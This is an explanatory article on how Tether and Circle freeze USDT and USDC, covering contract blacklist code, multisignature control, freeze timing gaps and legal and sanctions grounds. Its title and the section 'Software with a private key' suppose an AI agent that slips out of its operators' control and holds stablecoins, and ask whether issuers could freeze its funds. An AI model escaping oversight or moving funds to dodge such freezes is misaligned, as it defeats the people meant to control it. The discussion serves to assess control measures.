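# How Stablecoin Issuers Freeze Tokens, and What This Means for an AI That Holds Them

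## What it means to freeze a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a crypto token that a company sells for one dollar and promises to keep worth one dollar by holding assets of at least equal value. The two largest are USDT, from Tether, and USDC, from its American rival Circle. People use them to trade other crypto assets, send money abroad, and save in dollars where dollars are hard to get. Both companies can freeze any holder's tokens. Frozen tokens stay where they are, in public view, but the holder cannot move or otherwise use them unless the company lifts the freeze.

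The issuers of USDT and USDC can freeze tokens that other people hold. Crypto assets have a reputation for being under their owner's sole control, which is mostly accurate for Bitcoin but not for these two stablecoins. An ordinary payment shows why.

### A payment of 100 USDT

Suppose Ana owes Ben 100 dollars and they agree that she will pay in USDT on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers keep in matching copies, with no single company in charge. Ana and Ben each need an address, which is a string of letters and digits that works much like an account number. The ledger records what they hold at their addresses. No one assigns these addresses. Ana's wallet app picked a very large random number, her private key, and computed her address from it. The calculation can't be reversed, so anyone can see the address without learning the key.

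To pay Ben, the app writes an instruction (move 100 USDT from Ana's address to Ben's) and signs it with the private key. Only someone with the key could have produced the signature, and anyone can check it. The app then broadcasts the signed instruction. According to *CeFi vs. DeFi* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the transaction usually spreads from computer to computer until one of the machines that extend the ledger picks it up, partly because of the fee it offers. After a further wait, the transaction counts as final.

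The instruction goes to USDT's token contract, a program on the blockchain that records how many USDT each address has. The network's computers all run this program on the instruction. The program checks whether Ana's address is on a blacklist. If it isn't, and Ana has at least 100 USDT, the program lowers Ana's balance by 100 and raises Ben's by 100. If Ana started with 250 USDT and Ben with none, Ana now has 150 and Ben has 100.

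Nothing else happens. No token was ever on Ana's phone, and nothing travelled to Ben's. No Tether employee looked at the payment, and Tether may not know who Ana and Ben are. But Tether put the program there and decides which addresses go on the blacklist.

### What stands behind the token

Ben accepts an entry in a list as payment because somebody will give dollars for it. Tether says that every USDT corresponds to one dollar, that its reserves fully back the tokens, and that holders can redeem them under its terms of service. Redeeming a token means returning it to the issuer in exchange for the dollar, and reserves are the assets the issuer would pay from. At the end of September 2026, Tether listed about $191.5 billion in reserves against $183.5 billion in liabilities, according to NewsBTC's *Tether Reports $1.5B Q3 Profit as Excess USDT Reserves Near $8B* (2026). The data provider DIA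 notes that Tether holds most of its reserves in instruments backed by the US government and the rest in gold, secured loans and other assets.

For years outsiders had to take much of this on trust, because Tether published only attestations, in which an accountant confirms the company's financial position on a single date. Kharif (2026), in *Crypto firm Tether says KPMG completes long-promised audit*, reported in August that the company had received its first full independent audit. Tether pays its depositors nothing, invests their dollars and keeps the interest, according to the investment research site Sacra.

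In a 2021 primer on issuance, Tether divides the life of a token into four stages. The company authorises tokens in large batches, which wait in its treasury and don't yet count as circulating. It issues them when a customer pays in dollars. Later it redeems them, and it can then destroy them, which removes them from the ledger. So an issuer routinely creates and destroys tokens, independently of any freeze.

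Ben, however, can't redeem 100 USDT. When Tether reopened direct redemption in November 2018, it set a minimum of $100,000 and limited customers to one redemption a week. Sacra gives the same minimum, with a fee of 0.1%. Small holders therefore get their dollars by selling tokens to somebody else, usually on an exchange, a company that runs a market in crypto assets. A USDT is valuable to them only because they can send it to someone who wants it. A freeze blocks that transfer, so a frozen token is useless to them even if the reserves behind it are intact.

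### How large the two tokens are

On 27 November 2026, $173.55 billion of USDT and $69.14 billion of USDC were in circulation, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion*. Together they made up about 86% of all the stablecoins the article counts. The next largest token, Ethena's USDe, stood at under $5 billion. Someone who wants to hold dollars on a blockchain will therefore very probably hold tokens that Tether or Circle can freeze, though there are alternatives.

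Both totals had been higher earlier in the autumn. CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026) reports that the combined supply of all dollar stablecoins fell by $14.8 billion between 31 October and 26 November, the steepest monthly drop since May 2022. People often interpret a shrinking supply as a sign that holders are exchanging tokens for dollars and taking money out of the crypto market.

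The amount in circulation is also a poor guide to how much these tokens move. In the third quarter of 2026, $13.9 trillion of USDC was transferred on public blockchains, on an average supply of $73.3 billion, according to 蕃新聞's *Circle第三季營收8.65億美元年增17% ARC代幣預售撐腰、裁員約5%* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Circle's results. On average, each token moved roughly twice a day. Much of this is presumably trading software passing the same money back and forth, but it means that tokens an issuer wants to freeze may move before it can freeze them.

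DIA finds USDT on 35 blockchains, with slightly more than half of it on one called Tron. Ana and Ben could have made the same payment on Tron, with the same outcome and the same issuer.

### Holding the key and holding the money

Now suppose that Ana had paid Ben in bitcoin. Ana would have signed and broadcast the payment in much the same way, but Bitcoin has no issuer or token contract. Its ledger records bitcoins directly, and the network checks only that the signature is valid and that Ana has the coins. To stop the payment, somebody would have to get Ana's key and move the coins first, or persuade a great many of the network's independent operators to ignore Ana's transactions.

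Whoever holds the key to an address controls its USDT only as long as Tether leaves the address off its blacklist. The key is still necessary, since even Tether can't forge the holder's signature.

Qin and colleagues turn this into a test for telling decentralised finance from centralised finance. They ask whether users hold their own assets, whether any one party can block a transaction, and whether any one party can halt the whole service. A dollar in a bank fails the first question because the bank holds it. Bitcoin passes all three. USDT and USDC pass the first, since Ana holds the key, but fail the second. They therefore classed both tokens as centrally governed, although many people at the time thought the tokens were decentralised.

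An issuer can freeze only its own token. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, points out that if Circle blacklists an address, the other tokens at that address remain usable, and that bitcoin and ether (Ethereum's own currency) have no issuer who could freeze them. But an asset without an issuer can still be frozen if it is on a network that somebody runs. Arbitrum, a separate network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that can make emergency changes. The same article reports that the council froze 8,425 ether there after the theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026.

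The issuer's power to freeze tokens can also protect the holder. If a thief copies Ana's private key, the thief controls her bitcoin as completely as she did, and she has nobody to turn to. But if the thief takes USDT, Tether can block it at whatever address it has reached.

The power to freeze began as a response to theft. In November 2017 someone took about $31 million of USDT from Tether's own treasury, and the company released software that blocked the stolen tokens from moving. USDC's first freeze was much smaller. In June 2020 the consortium that then ran the token for Circle and the exchange Coinbase blocked an address with $100,000 at the request of law enforcement, according to CoinDesk's *Circle Confirms Freezing $100K in USDC at Law Enforcement's Request* (2020). Six years later, after the Binance theft, Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion within hours, by Daodu's count.

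### Other ways to stop someone's money

News reports use "frozen", "seized" and "locked" loosely, and the differences matter for what the holder can still do.

| Measure | Who takes it | Effect on the tokens | What the holder can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The issuer | They stay at the address, and the contract refuses to transfer them | Use any other asset at the address |
| Seizure | A government, often with the issuer's help | Control passes to someone else | Contest it in court |
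| Refusal to redeem | The issuer | None | Send or sell them to anyone |
| Account lock | An exchange | None; they remain at the exchange's own address | Appeal to the exchange |

A freeze stops a holder from using the tokens but does not settle who owns them, and it can be reversed. The policy CoinDesk described in 2020 barred a blacklisted address from sending or receiving USDC, and let the consortium undo its decision later.

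A freeze is often the first step toward seizure. In April 2026 Tether (2026) announced that it had helped the US government freeze $344 million of USDT at two addresses. The freeze stopped the money from moving but didn't give it to the government. To transfer the value to someone else, the issuer has to delete the frozen tokens and create new ones at another address. Qin and colleagues found that Tether had already destroyed nearly 44 million blacklisted USDT by 2021. Bitcoin can't be deleted and reissued this way, so a government that wants to seize it needs the private key or the cooperation of someone who has it.

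When an issuer refuses to redeem a single holder's tokens, it's mostly an inconvenience, because the holder can still sell them to someone else. In 2023 Tether changed its terms to exclude certain companies with owners or directors in Singapore, and AMBCrypto reported that the Singapore firm Cake DeFi could consequently no longer exchange USDT for dollars with Tether. But a company in that position can sell its tokens on the open market the same day, since the token contract has no record of who is a customer. Issuers reserve the right to refuse redemption in their contracts. Paxos' *Stablecoin Terms & Conditions*, which covers other dollar tokens, restricts redemption to customers and allows Paxos to turn away even a verified customer, for instance if it believes that paying out would break the law. If an issuer refused to redeem anyone's tokens, the market price would presumably collapse.

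An exchange can also lock a customer's account, which works differently. Most people who own crypto through an exchange have no private key. The exchange keeps customers' tokens at its own addresses and records privately how much each customer owns. When it locks Ana's account, it stops taking instructions from her, which it can do with bitcoin as easily as with USDT. The lock isn't recorded on the blockchain. Because the exchange pools its customers' tokens, an issuer can't easily freeze just one customer's. Blacklisting the exchange's address would block every customer whose tokens are there, and the 2020 policy named such mixed funds as a ground on which the consortium might object to a request.

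### Software with a private key

None of the steps in Ana's payment required her to be a person. A bank requires a passport or driver's licence and usually proof of address, and Qin and colleagues put the time for such checks at a few hours to several weeks. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions over many steps, can generate a blockchain address from a random number, receive USDT or USDC there, and sign payments, all without a bank account. If it deals only with others on the blockchain, it can also do so without an identity check. Agents already pay for things this way, often enough that ASPERN's *Stablecoins* tracks how much of their spending uses each dollar token. If such an agent slipped out of its operators' control, or was spending stolen money, there would be no bank to contact, but Tether and Circle can each freeze their own tokens at any address without the key or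 the agent's cooperation. Someone would first have to identify the right address while the money was still there and still in a token that an issuer can freeze. How likely is that, and how much would a freeze take away from the agent?

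## How the USDT and USDC contracts block an address

Tether and Circle both publish the code of their token contracts, so anyone can read how a freeze works. Both contracts check a blacklist before they move tokens. They differ in which addresses they check and in how each company organises the keys that can edit the list.

### The USDT code

The Ethereum contract, which Alchemy (a company that makes tools for blockchain developers) reproduces in full, contains a table called `isBlackListed`. It gives every address the value true or false, and for nearly all of them the value is false. Three functions, meaning commands that someone can send to the contract, deal with blocked addresses:

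- `addBlackList` sets an address's entry to true.
- `removeBlackList` sets it back to false.
- `destroyBlackFunds` reduces an address's balance to zero and lowers the total supply by the same amount. It works only on an address that is already on the blacklist.

All three functions carry the condition `onlyOwner`, which means the contract runs them only when the command comes from the owner address, which Tether controls. Each also leaves a public record on the blockchain, called an event, so outsiders can count freezes without Tether's help.

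The functions take only an address. Tether can't freeze 300 of the 1,000 tokens at an address or set an end date for the freeze, and the contract has no field for a reason. `destroyBlackFunds` always deletes the whole balance. BlockSec's *USDT Blacklist 2026* (2026) points out that the code calls the address to be frozen `_evilUser`. The name suggests that the programmers had wrongdoers in mind, but it doesn't affect what the function does.

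One line in the transfer function, `require(!isBlackListed[msg.sender])`, enforces the freeze. It cancels the payment if the sender is on the blacklist.

A holder can also approve another address, typically that of a trading or lending program, to take tokens up to some limit. The program then collects them by calling `transferFrom`. The contract checks whether the holder is blocked but doesn't check the program, so if Ana approves a program and her address is later frozen, the program can no longer take her tokens. Neither function checks the recipient.

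### The USDC code

Circle divides similar powers among several roles, each held by an address. According to Circle's design document, the blacklister can add addresses to the blacklist or remove them. The pauser can stop the whole token. Minters can create tokens and delete tokens they hold. The owner can reassign any of these roles but cannot replace the admin, who can replace the contract's code.

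USDC's check is broader than Tether's. A blacklisted address can't send or receive USDC, or use an approval to collect someone else's tokens. Spark's *Stablecoin Blacklist* includes a simplified copy of the code, in which this check is a condition called `notBlacklisted`. Before version 2.2 of the contract, a blacklisted address couldn't grant approvals either. Circle dropped that restriction because an approval has no effect if the tokens can't move.

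Circle's document describes no counterpart to `destroyBlackFunds`. A minter can delete only its own tokens, and cannot do so while blacklisted. BlockSec says Circle has "equivalent" blacklist and burn functions, which is misleading on this point. To delete a frozen balance at someone else's address, Circle would apparently have to change the code first, which it has the power to do.

### One address under both contracts

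Suppose Ana's address holds 1,000 tokens when the issuer blacklists it. She tries to send 200 to Ben. Then Carla, who hasn't heard about the freeze, pays Ana 50. Later, the issuer lifts the freeze.

| Step | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer blacklists Ana's address | Balance stays at 1,000 | Balance stays at 1,000 |
| Ana tries to send 200 | Fails; balance 1,000 | Fails; balance 1,000 |
| Carla sends Ana 50 | Succeeds; balance 1,050 | Fails; balance 1,000 and Carla keeps her 50 |
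| The issuer lifts the freeze | Ana can spend 1,050 | Ana can spend 1,000 |

After the blacklisting, Ana's wallet app will still show 1,000 tokens, and she may not notice anything until she tries to pay. When the payment fails, the network undoes the whole transaction but still charges her a fee. Qin and colleagues note that this is generally true of failed transactions.

The two contracts treat Carla's payment differently. USDT's contract checks that Carla isn't on the blacklist, then moves her 50 tokens to Ana's address, where they are frozen. Carla's app correctly reports that the payment succeeded. If Tether had called `destroyBlackFunds` before lifting the freeze, it would have deleted all 1,050 tokens, including Carla's 50, and removing Ana from the blacklist afterwards would not have restored them.

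Payments like Carla's are common, and many seem to be mistakes. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026) counted $918 million of USDT paid into addresses that Tether had already frozen, on Ethereum and Tron together, up to 12 August 2026. Nearly three in ten of the frozen addresses it examined received something after the freeze. Some of the payers presumably belonged to the same group as the recipient, so not all of the money came from innocent strangers. BlockSec's *$1.26 Billion Frozen* describes a frozen address as unable to receive USDT, but the code allows it and these payments show that it happens. BlockSec's later guide, *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), describes this correctly for Ethereum.

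Circle's rule protects payers better, but Tether's has one advantage for investigators, because money sent to a frozen address gets stuck there instead of staying with the sender. Nothing suggests that Tether chose the rule for this reason. Payers can avoid losing money this way by first checking the USDT contract, where anyone can look up whether an address is on the blacklist.

### Stopping or replacing the whole contract

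Both issuers can also pause all transfers. The owner of the USDT contract does this by calling `pause`, and transfers stay blocked until the owner calls `unpause`. Circle's pauser can do the same for USDC, which also prevents tokens from being created or deleted. Circle's document reserves pausing for a serious bug or a serious theft of keys. Both issuers can still edit their blacklists during a pause.

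A pause would stop a thief whose address the issuer hasn't yet identified, but it would also block every other holder on that blockchain. There is some evidence that such broad measures work no better than narrow ones. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined 705 thefts and other exploits on blockchains and sorted the emergency responses by how broad they were. Narrow responses, such as freezing single accounts, contained the damage about as successfully as broad ones and were slightly faster at the median. This is only indirect evidence about USDT and USDC, because few of those incidents involved a dollar token's own contract.

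The power to change the rules is more far-reaching. USDC on Ethereum consists of two programs. The first, called the proxy, has a permanent address, stores everyone's balances, and forwards each instruction to the second, which contains the rules. The admin can point the proxy to a different program with new rules. Holders keep their balances and don't have to do anything, but the new rules then determine what they can do with their tokens.

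USDT's Ethereum contract has a cruder version of this. The owner can call `deprecate` and name a successor contract. The old contract then passes transfers on to the successor, but still checks its own blacklist first. No function reverses this, though the owner can name another successor.

The table above describes the current contracts. Circle could add a function for deleting frozen balances, or Tether could introduce a new contract that checks recipients, and neither would need holders' consent.

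### A separate freeze on every blockchain

USDT on Ethereum and USDT on Tron are separate tokens, with separate contracts and separate blacklists. If Tether freezes an address on Tron, the same person's address on Ethereum still works. A USDC freeze also covers only the blockchain on which Circle carried it out, according to Eagle Virtual, a website that tracks blacklists. A private key gives the same address on Ethereum and on the many networks that copy its design. If Ana holds USDC at one such address on five networks, Circle has to know about all five holdings and send a separate transaction to freeze each one.

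Tron's USDT contract copies the Ethereum one, and its blacklist functions emit the same kinds of events, but people use the two networks differently. Bitquery puts the cost of a USDT transfer at cents on Tron and dollars on Ethereum. *Decoding TRON* (2025) found that nearly half of the users who called any contract on Tron called USDT's directly. It also counted about 1.75 billion USDT transfers in its data, against 805 additions to the blacklist, 51 removals and 303 deletions of frozen balances. That is roughly one freeze for every 2.2 million transfers. Tether has since frozen many more addresses on Tron, where it now makes most of its freezes.

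The issuer's powers can differ on other networks. On the Polygon network, people use USDT0, a version of USDT that represents USDT locked on Ethereum. Its main administrator can create tokens, delete a blocked user's balance, and override the blocklist during a transfer, according to OpenZeppelin (2025), a company that audits contract code. The original Ethereum contract has no such override, so its owner would have to take the address off the blacklist, let the transfer through, and add it back to the list.

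To freeze all of a person's tokens, an issuer therefore needs a list of that person's addresses on each network and must send a separate transaction for each address.

### Several signatures for one freeze

The USDT contract accepts blacklisting commands only from its owner address. On Ethereum, that address is a multisignature wallet, a program that acts only when enough key holders approve. A guide to the USDT contract in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists six key holders, three of whom must approve. One of them proposes a call to `addBlackList`. Once three have approved, the wallet sends the command to the token contract, which checks only that it came from the owner. Bitquery describes the switch as worked by a "single key", which matches the contract's check for one owner but is misleading about how many people take part.

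Because Tether needs three of six keys to freeze an address, two rogue employees can't do it alone, and a thief would have to get three keys. Tether can lose three keys and still act, but it can't if four key holders are asleep, unreachable or unwilling. A higher threshold would make misuse harder and freezes slower.

Collecting approvals takes time. On Tron, one signer publicly submits the freeze and a second confirms it, and the address can still send tokens in between. That gap has lasted up to 44 minutes, according to BlockSec. CoinGape's *USDT Issuer Tether Under Fire for Multi-Sig Lag Enabling Crypto Laundering* reports that the security firm PeckShield considers this a known weakness of multisignature wallets and suggested that Tether put the request and all the signatures into one transaction. The signers would still need time to agree, but the freeze would take effect as soon as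 the request became public.

Circle does something closer to this. *Circle USD (USDC) on Aave X Layer Assessments* (LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, 2026) examines USDC for the lending service Aave on X Layer, a network where Circle began issuing the token in July 2026. The rules there match those of Circle's main USDC contracts. Aave Labs found that the blacklister and the other important roles belong to wallets that use multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold a piece of a key and jointly produce one signature without ever assembling the whole key. The blockchain records an ordinary signature from an ordinary address. The approvals take place in private, so the public should see no sign of a freeze before it happens.

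But outsiders then can't check how many people approved. Tesseract Academy's *USDC Has a Different Upgrade Key on Every Chain* (2026) traced who can replace the code of USDC on Ethereum and five similar networks. It found six different addresses, each of which looked like one ordinary key. Tesseract Academy considers it nearly certain that Circle guards these keys well, but control split carefully among nine people would look the same on the blockchain as a single key on a laptop. On Solana, a network built differently, Circle uses visible multisignature control. Two of four signers must approve a freeze, and two of a separate group of four must approve the creation of tokens.

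Outsiders can thus verify Tether's arrangement, but its public waiting period gives warning of a freeze. Circle's arrangement on Ethereum avoids the warning but requires outsiders to trust Circle. PeckShield's proposal would avoid both problems, because the blockchain would still enforce the number of signatures and there would be no public waiting period.

### When one address holds many people's tokens

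Like exchanges, trading and lending programs on the blockchain pool their customers' tokens at one address, so freezing that address blocks everyone whose tokens are there. The program keeps its own record of who is owed what, but the token contract doesn't read that record.

If Tether blacklists a trading pool's address, USDT can still enter the pool but can't leave. The pool's USDC is unaffected, so everyone with money in the pool has a reason to withdraw in USDC before the others do. Suppose the pool holds 600 USDT and 600 USDC, and twelve people have each contributed 100 dollars' worth. If the pool paid each person in full, the first six would get 100 USDC each and the last six would be left with a claim on frozen USDT. Qin and colleagues compare this to a bank run. Unlike a bank, the pool keeps allowing withdrawals, but its pricing formula gives people a worse rate the further their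 withdrawals push it out of balance. Even those who leave early may therefore lose something, and the last to leave lose the most.

A lending pool is more complicated because other people's loans depend on it. Borrowers deposit assets worth more than their loan. If those assets lose too much value, anyone may repay the debt and take the assets at a discount, which is how the pool avoids losses. Aave Labs warns that a USDC freeze can interrupt this process. If Circle blacklisted the address where a pool keeps its USDC, nobody could send USDC there to repay a loan, and bad debts could build up while lenders waited for their money. Under Tether's rule, repayments would still arrive and close the loans, but lenders couldn't withdraw the money.

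Some bridges, services that move tokens from one blockchain to another, concentrate the risk further. USDT0 locks USDT in a contract on Ethereum and creates the same number of USDT0 on other networks. Three of five key holders operate that contract, according to *How Secure is USDT0?*. If Tether blacklisted the contract, people could still transfer USDT0 on the other networks, each of which has its own blacklist, but nobody could convert it back into ordinary USDT. Tether could then destroy the USDT backing USDT0 by calling `destroyBlackFunds`. ChainSecurity's *USDT0 Audit* therefore lists the owner of the USDT contract among the parties that users have to trust. Tether has little reason to do this to a version of its own token, but an independent bridge of the same design would be equally exposed.

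Circle's own bridge has no locked pool to freeze, because it deletes USDC on the network that the tokens leave and creates new USDC on the network where they arrive. A blacklisted address still can't hand over its tokens, and Circle's contract won't create tokens for an address on the destination network's blacklist.

### Who could misuse the switch

Elem and Talmon consider emergency powers an additional target for attack and abuse, despite their benefits. For a stablecoin, the threats are an insider, someone who steals the issuer's keys, and a government that can give the issuer orders. The contracts offer some protection against insiders and key thieves, but hardly any against such a government.

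One owner address has every power over the USDT contract, so anyone who controlled three of its six Ethereum keys could freeze an exchange's main address and block withdrawals for all its customers. They could also delete frozen balances, create new USDT for themselves, and call `transferOwnership` to hand the contract to an address of their own. The change of owner would take effect immediately, and Tether could not reverse it from its old wallet. The owner can also charge a fee on transfers, which must stay below 0.2% and below 50 USDT. This is the least dangerous of the owner's powers and the only one with a numerical limit in the code.

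Tether would still have the dollars, and it could presumably refuse to redeem tokens that a thief created, provided it could tell them apart from the rest. It announced that it would not redeem the tokens stolen from its treasury in 2017 (Tether, 2017). That attacker got tokens and not control of a blacklist, but the theft shows that the company's wallets have failed before.

Because Circle separates its roles, a thief who takes over one of them can usually do only limited damage. Somebody who took over the blacklister could freeze any number of addresses but couldn't create or delete a token, and the owner could appoint a new blacklister and undo the freezes. The admin is the exception, because it can replace the contract's code with code that does anything. For this reason, LlamaRisk calls replacing the code the function with the highest impact in the system, and Tesseract Academy argues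 that the separation of roles isn't real on Ethereum and similar networks. None of Circle's roles has a timelock, an enforced wait between a decision and its effect. That is sensible for freezes, since a wait would defeat their purpose, but harder to defend for code changes. Because the roles are separate, Circle could delay code changes without delaying freezes.

| Safeguard | USDT on Ethereum | USDC on Ethereum and similar networks |
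|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Three of six signatures, publicly visible | Several parties, according to Aave Labs; not visible |
| Separate powers | No; one owner address has them all | Yes, except that the admin can replace the code |
| Enforced wait before changes | None in the token contract | None |
| Cap on how much the issuer can freeze | None | None |
| Outside audit of the code | Yes | Yes, but the report on the current version isn't public |

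OpenZeppelin found no critical or high-severity problems in Tether's token code, but its review did not cover the multisignature wallet, which a thief would have to compromise. Circle pays outsiders who report flaws in its contracts, but LlamaRisk notes that the top reward is $5,000, a tenth of the minimum it recommends.

The least documented part is how the companies protect the keys. QRI's *Tether USDT* (2026) found no public account by Tether of how it does this, but the report is an AI-generated draft evaluation and therefore weak evidence. Circle's use of multi-party computation is better documented, though outsiders can't confirm it from the blockchain either. Both companies depend on a kind of cryptography that a large enough quantum computer could eventually break, as *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains.

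No court or ministry has a key to either contract, so an official who wants a freeze has to get the company to carry it out. Companies can resist for a while. In August 2022, Tether left addresses linked to the mixing service Tornado Cash unfrozen after the US Treasury had sanctioned it (Schwartz 2022, *Tether ignores Treasury’s sanction of Tornado Cash*). But the law can compel them, sometimes out of public view. Circle froze 16 business wallets in a civil case whose records were sealed, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny*. Multisignature control stops one dishonest signer, but if all the signers work for a company that has received an order, they will probably all sign. Protection against a bad order has to come from the courts and from the issuer's own rules about which requests it accepts.

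## When Tether and Circle agree to freeze

Tether often freezes an address because the police ask it to. Circle has usually wanted a court order first, although it acted within hours of the theft from Binance in October 2026. Both companies also enforce US sanctions and claim a right to freeze addresses on their own judgement. Tether uses that right, but Circle says it doesn't.

| Ground for a freeze | Tether | Circle |
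|---|---|---|
| Court order | Freezes | Freezes, but may object if the address pools many people's money |
| Police request without an order | Often freezes | Usually refused before October 2026 |
| US sanctions list | Freezes under a voluntary policy since December 2023 | Freezes because US law requires it |
| The company's own analysis | Freezes | Only for threats to USDC itself under its policy; its terms of use allow more |

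### The companies' own rules

According to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide for holders by the law firm EMM Legal, Tether freezes an address when an agency asks, when the address belongs to someone under US sanctions, or when monitoring software flags it. The guide also lists restrictions by exchanges, but those are account locks, which Tether doesn't control.

Holders will find the software flags hardest to predict. The software follows tokens from address to address and estimates how close each address is to known crimes, and Tether decides how close is close enough to freeze. Suppose a scammer pays 10,000 USDT to a currency dealer, who uses 6,000 of it to buy a car from Ana. Ana's address is now two payments away from a scam she has never heard of. EMM Legal warns that exchanges, funds and company treasuries run the same risk.

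hongkong-fintech.hk's *Whitepaper（Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk）* (2026) gives similar grounds for stablecoin issuers in general, plus one that has little to do with crime. Issuers sometimes restrict addresses during a technical migration, or when they change which blockchains they support.

Circle's access denial policy starts from the opposite end. Under the policy, Circle refuses to block individual addresses unless one of two exceptions applies:

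- Circle decides, "in its sole discretion", that leaving an address alone would threaten the security, integrity or reliability of its stablecoin network.
- A law, a regulation or a legal order requires the block. The order has to come from a US authority, a US court or another government with jurisdiction over Circle.

Circle's example of a threat to the network is the theft of a minter's key, which would let the thief create USDC that nobody had paid for. An ordinary theft fits this exception badly. Stealing a billion existing USDC from an exchange harms the exchange, but every token is still backed by a dollar.

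Circle may still object to an order that covers pooled funds if it thinks freezing them would endanger its stablecoin. CryptoSlate describes a later wording of the policy that names US and French authorities, presumably because Circle runs its European business from France.

Circle's terms of use are much looser. By CryptoSlate's account, they let Circle block any address that it decides, in its sole discretion, may be tied to illegal activity, and they don't require it to check where anyone's USDC came from. So when Circle declines to freeze stolen tokens, it is following a narrower policy than its terms allow, one it chose and could change. But the terms may not protect Circle against everyone, because a person who bought USDC from a stranger may never have agreed to them.

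### What happens to a police request

Suppose a scammer persuades Ben to send 40,000 tokens to a fake investment site. Ben goes to the police, and a detective traces the tokens on the public ledger to an address that still holds them.

If they are USDT, the detective can write to Tether, identify the address, and explain its link to an active investigation. EMM Legal notes that agencies often do this before any formal legal proceedings begin. Tether weighs the request without a judge and, if it agrees, its key holders sign the command that blocks the address. Neither EMM Legal's guide nor Tether's announcement of its sanctions policy contains a standard of proof, so the decision depends largely on how far Tether trusts the agency and its evidence.

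Tether works with more than 340 agencies in 65 countries, according to EMM Legal. Gizmodo reported that earlier in 2026 Tether froze over $500 million for Turkish authorities investigating an illegal gambling and money-laundering ring. With so many countries involved, Tether must sometimes judge requests from police in countries where the courts are weak or politically controlled. A holder in such a country might reasonably prefer Circle's rule.

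On Tron, Tether also works through the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which it set up in September 2024 with the organisation behind Tron and TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto payments. An investigator who contacts the unit reaches both people who can find the right address and people who can block it. By the unit's own figures, it had helped freeze more than $100 million by January 2025 and more than $250 million by August 2025. Binance then became the first outside company to join the unit's wider programme.

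If Ben had lost USDC instead, the detective would until recently have needed a court order. Detectives usually take the evidence to a prosecutor, who asks a judge for the order. Under US law, a judge must find probable cause to issue a seizure warrant, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the property is connected to a crime. Circle then carries out the judge's decision, whereas Tether would have made the decision itself.

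Circle can freeze tokens quickly once it has a court order, but getting the order takes time. In August 2025, a Wisconsin county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, and Circle did so immediately, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). But Scott Simons, a police detective in Milwaukee County, told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases around the country in which Circle declined a police request or the court order came too late.

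Neither company warns the holder before a freeze, since the holder could then move the tokens first. EMM Legal complains that people whose USDT Tether has frozen often get no explanation afterwards either, and first have to work out whether Tether, a police force or a sanctions listing was behind it. Even a court order doesn't guarantee notice. When Circle froze 16 business wallets under a sealed order in March 2026, the owners had no advance notice, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026). Circle's rule means that somebody outside the company has looked at the evidence before USDC is frozen, but the holder doesn't get to answer it first.

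### Freezes for sanctions

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organisations that US persons may not deal with. An entry can include blockchain addresses. An issuer enforcing the list can act on a listed address without weighing evidence, because the government has already made the decision. Linking a listed person to an unlisted address still requires evidence.

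Circle is a US company, so it has to comply with US sanctions. On 8 August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that pools many users' crypto so that outsiders can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. Circle said afterwards that its compliance systems had worked that day. Tether left the sanctioned addresses alone, and Blockworks' *16 months later, Tether finally bends to OFAC* quotes its reasoning. Tether thought that freezing such addresses unilaterally could be "highly disruptive and reckless", and it would wait for explicit instructions from US law enforcement.

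Circle made a similar argument about stolen tokens in 2026. The two companies have in a sense swapped reputations, though Circle's position has been fairly consistent. It treats a sanctions listing as a legal command and gives less weight to a theft victim's request.

Tether changed its mind on 1 December 2023, when it announced that it would freeze addresses connected with people on OFAC's sanctions list, including those that OFAC had listed earlier (Tether, 2023). It already applied sanctions controls to its direct customers, and the new policy extended them to the secondary market, meaning everyone who gets USDT from somebody other than Tether. Blockworks counted 161 addresses that Tether froze soon afterwards, some of them linked to Tornado Cash. Tether calls the policy voluntary, so it could drop it, though that would presumably do it serious political harm in Washington.

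The sums grew in 2026. In January Tether froze $182 million at five Tron addresses, which Gizmodo connects to efforts by Venezuela's state oil company, PdVSA, to evade sanctions. In April it froze $344 million linked to Iran. *Tether Takes Action Against Illicit Activities by Freezing $344 Million in USDT* (Miller, 2026) reports that Tether acted on information from OFAC and US law enforcement. Tether froze more Iranian-linked tokens in July, and the total at addresses linked to Iran's central bank has reached about $475 million.

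Bloomberg's *Iran Turns to Crypto Assets to Offset Rial Crisis, Report Says* (2026) covers research by Elliptic, a blockchain analysis company, which used leaked documents to show that Iran's central bank had bought more than $500 million of dollar tokens in the previous year. The bank made two purchases of USDT in April and May 2025. Until June 2025, most of the funds went to an Iranian exchange, where customers could hold or trade the tokens.

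Tether's critics say it does too little. *Blumenthal Probes Tether on Its Role in Iranian Shadow Banking*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, describes an inquiry by Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. He argued that USDT had given Iran access to an international payment system that sanctions otherwise deny it, and raised similar concerns about Russian money laundering. In September 2026, Democratic investigators in the Senate went further and charged that USDT had served Iran's shadow banking, the network of front companies and exchanges that moves money outside the regular banks.

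ICIJ reported that Huione, a Cambodian financial group, moved at least $1.4 billion in USDT, some of it after the United States had named the group a money-laundering organisation. Tether responded that it "unequivocally condemns the illegal use of stablecoins" and is committed to fighting it.

The Iranian freezes offer some support for both sides. Tether blocked hundreds of millions of dollars when US authorities identified the addresses. But the April freeze came about a year after the purchases that Elliptic traced, and three months after Elliptic published its findings. There is no evidence that the frozen tokens were the ones the central bank had bought. Even so, a government under some of the world's heaviest sanctions evidently used USDT for a long time before Tether stopped it. Tether can't act sooner if its policy is to wait for US authorities to identify addresses.

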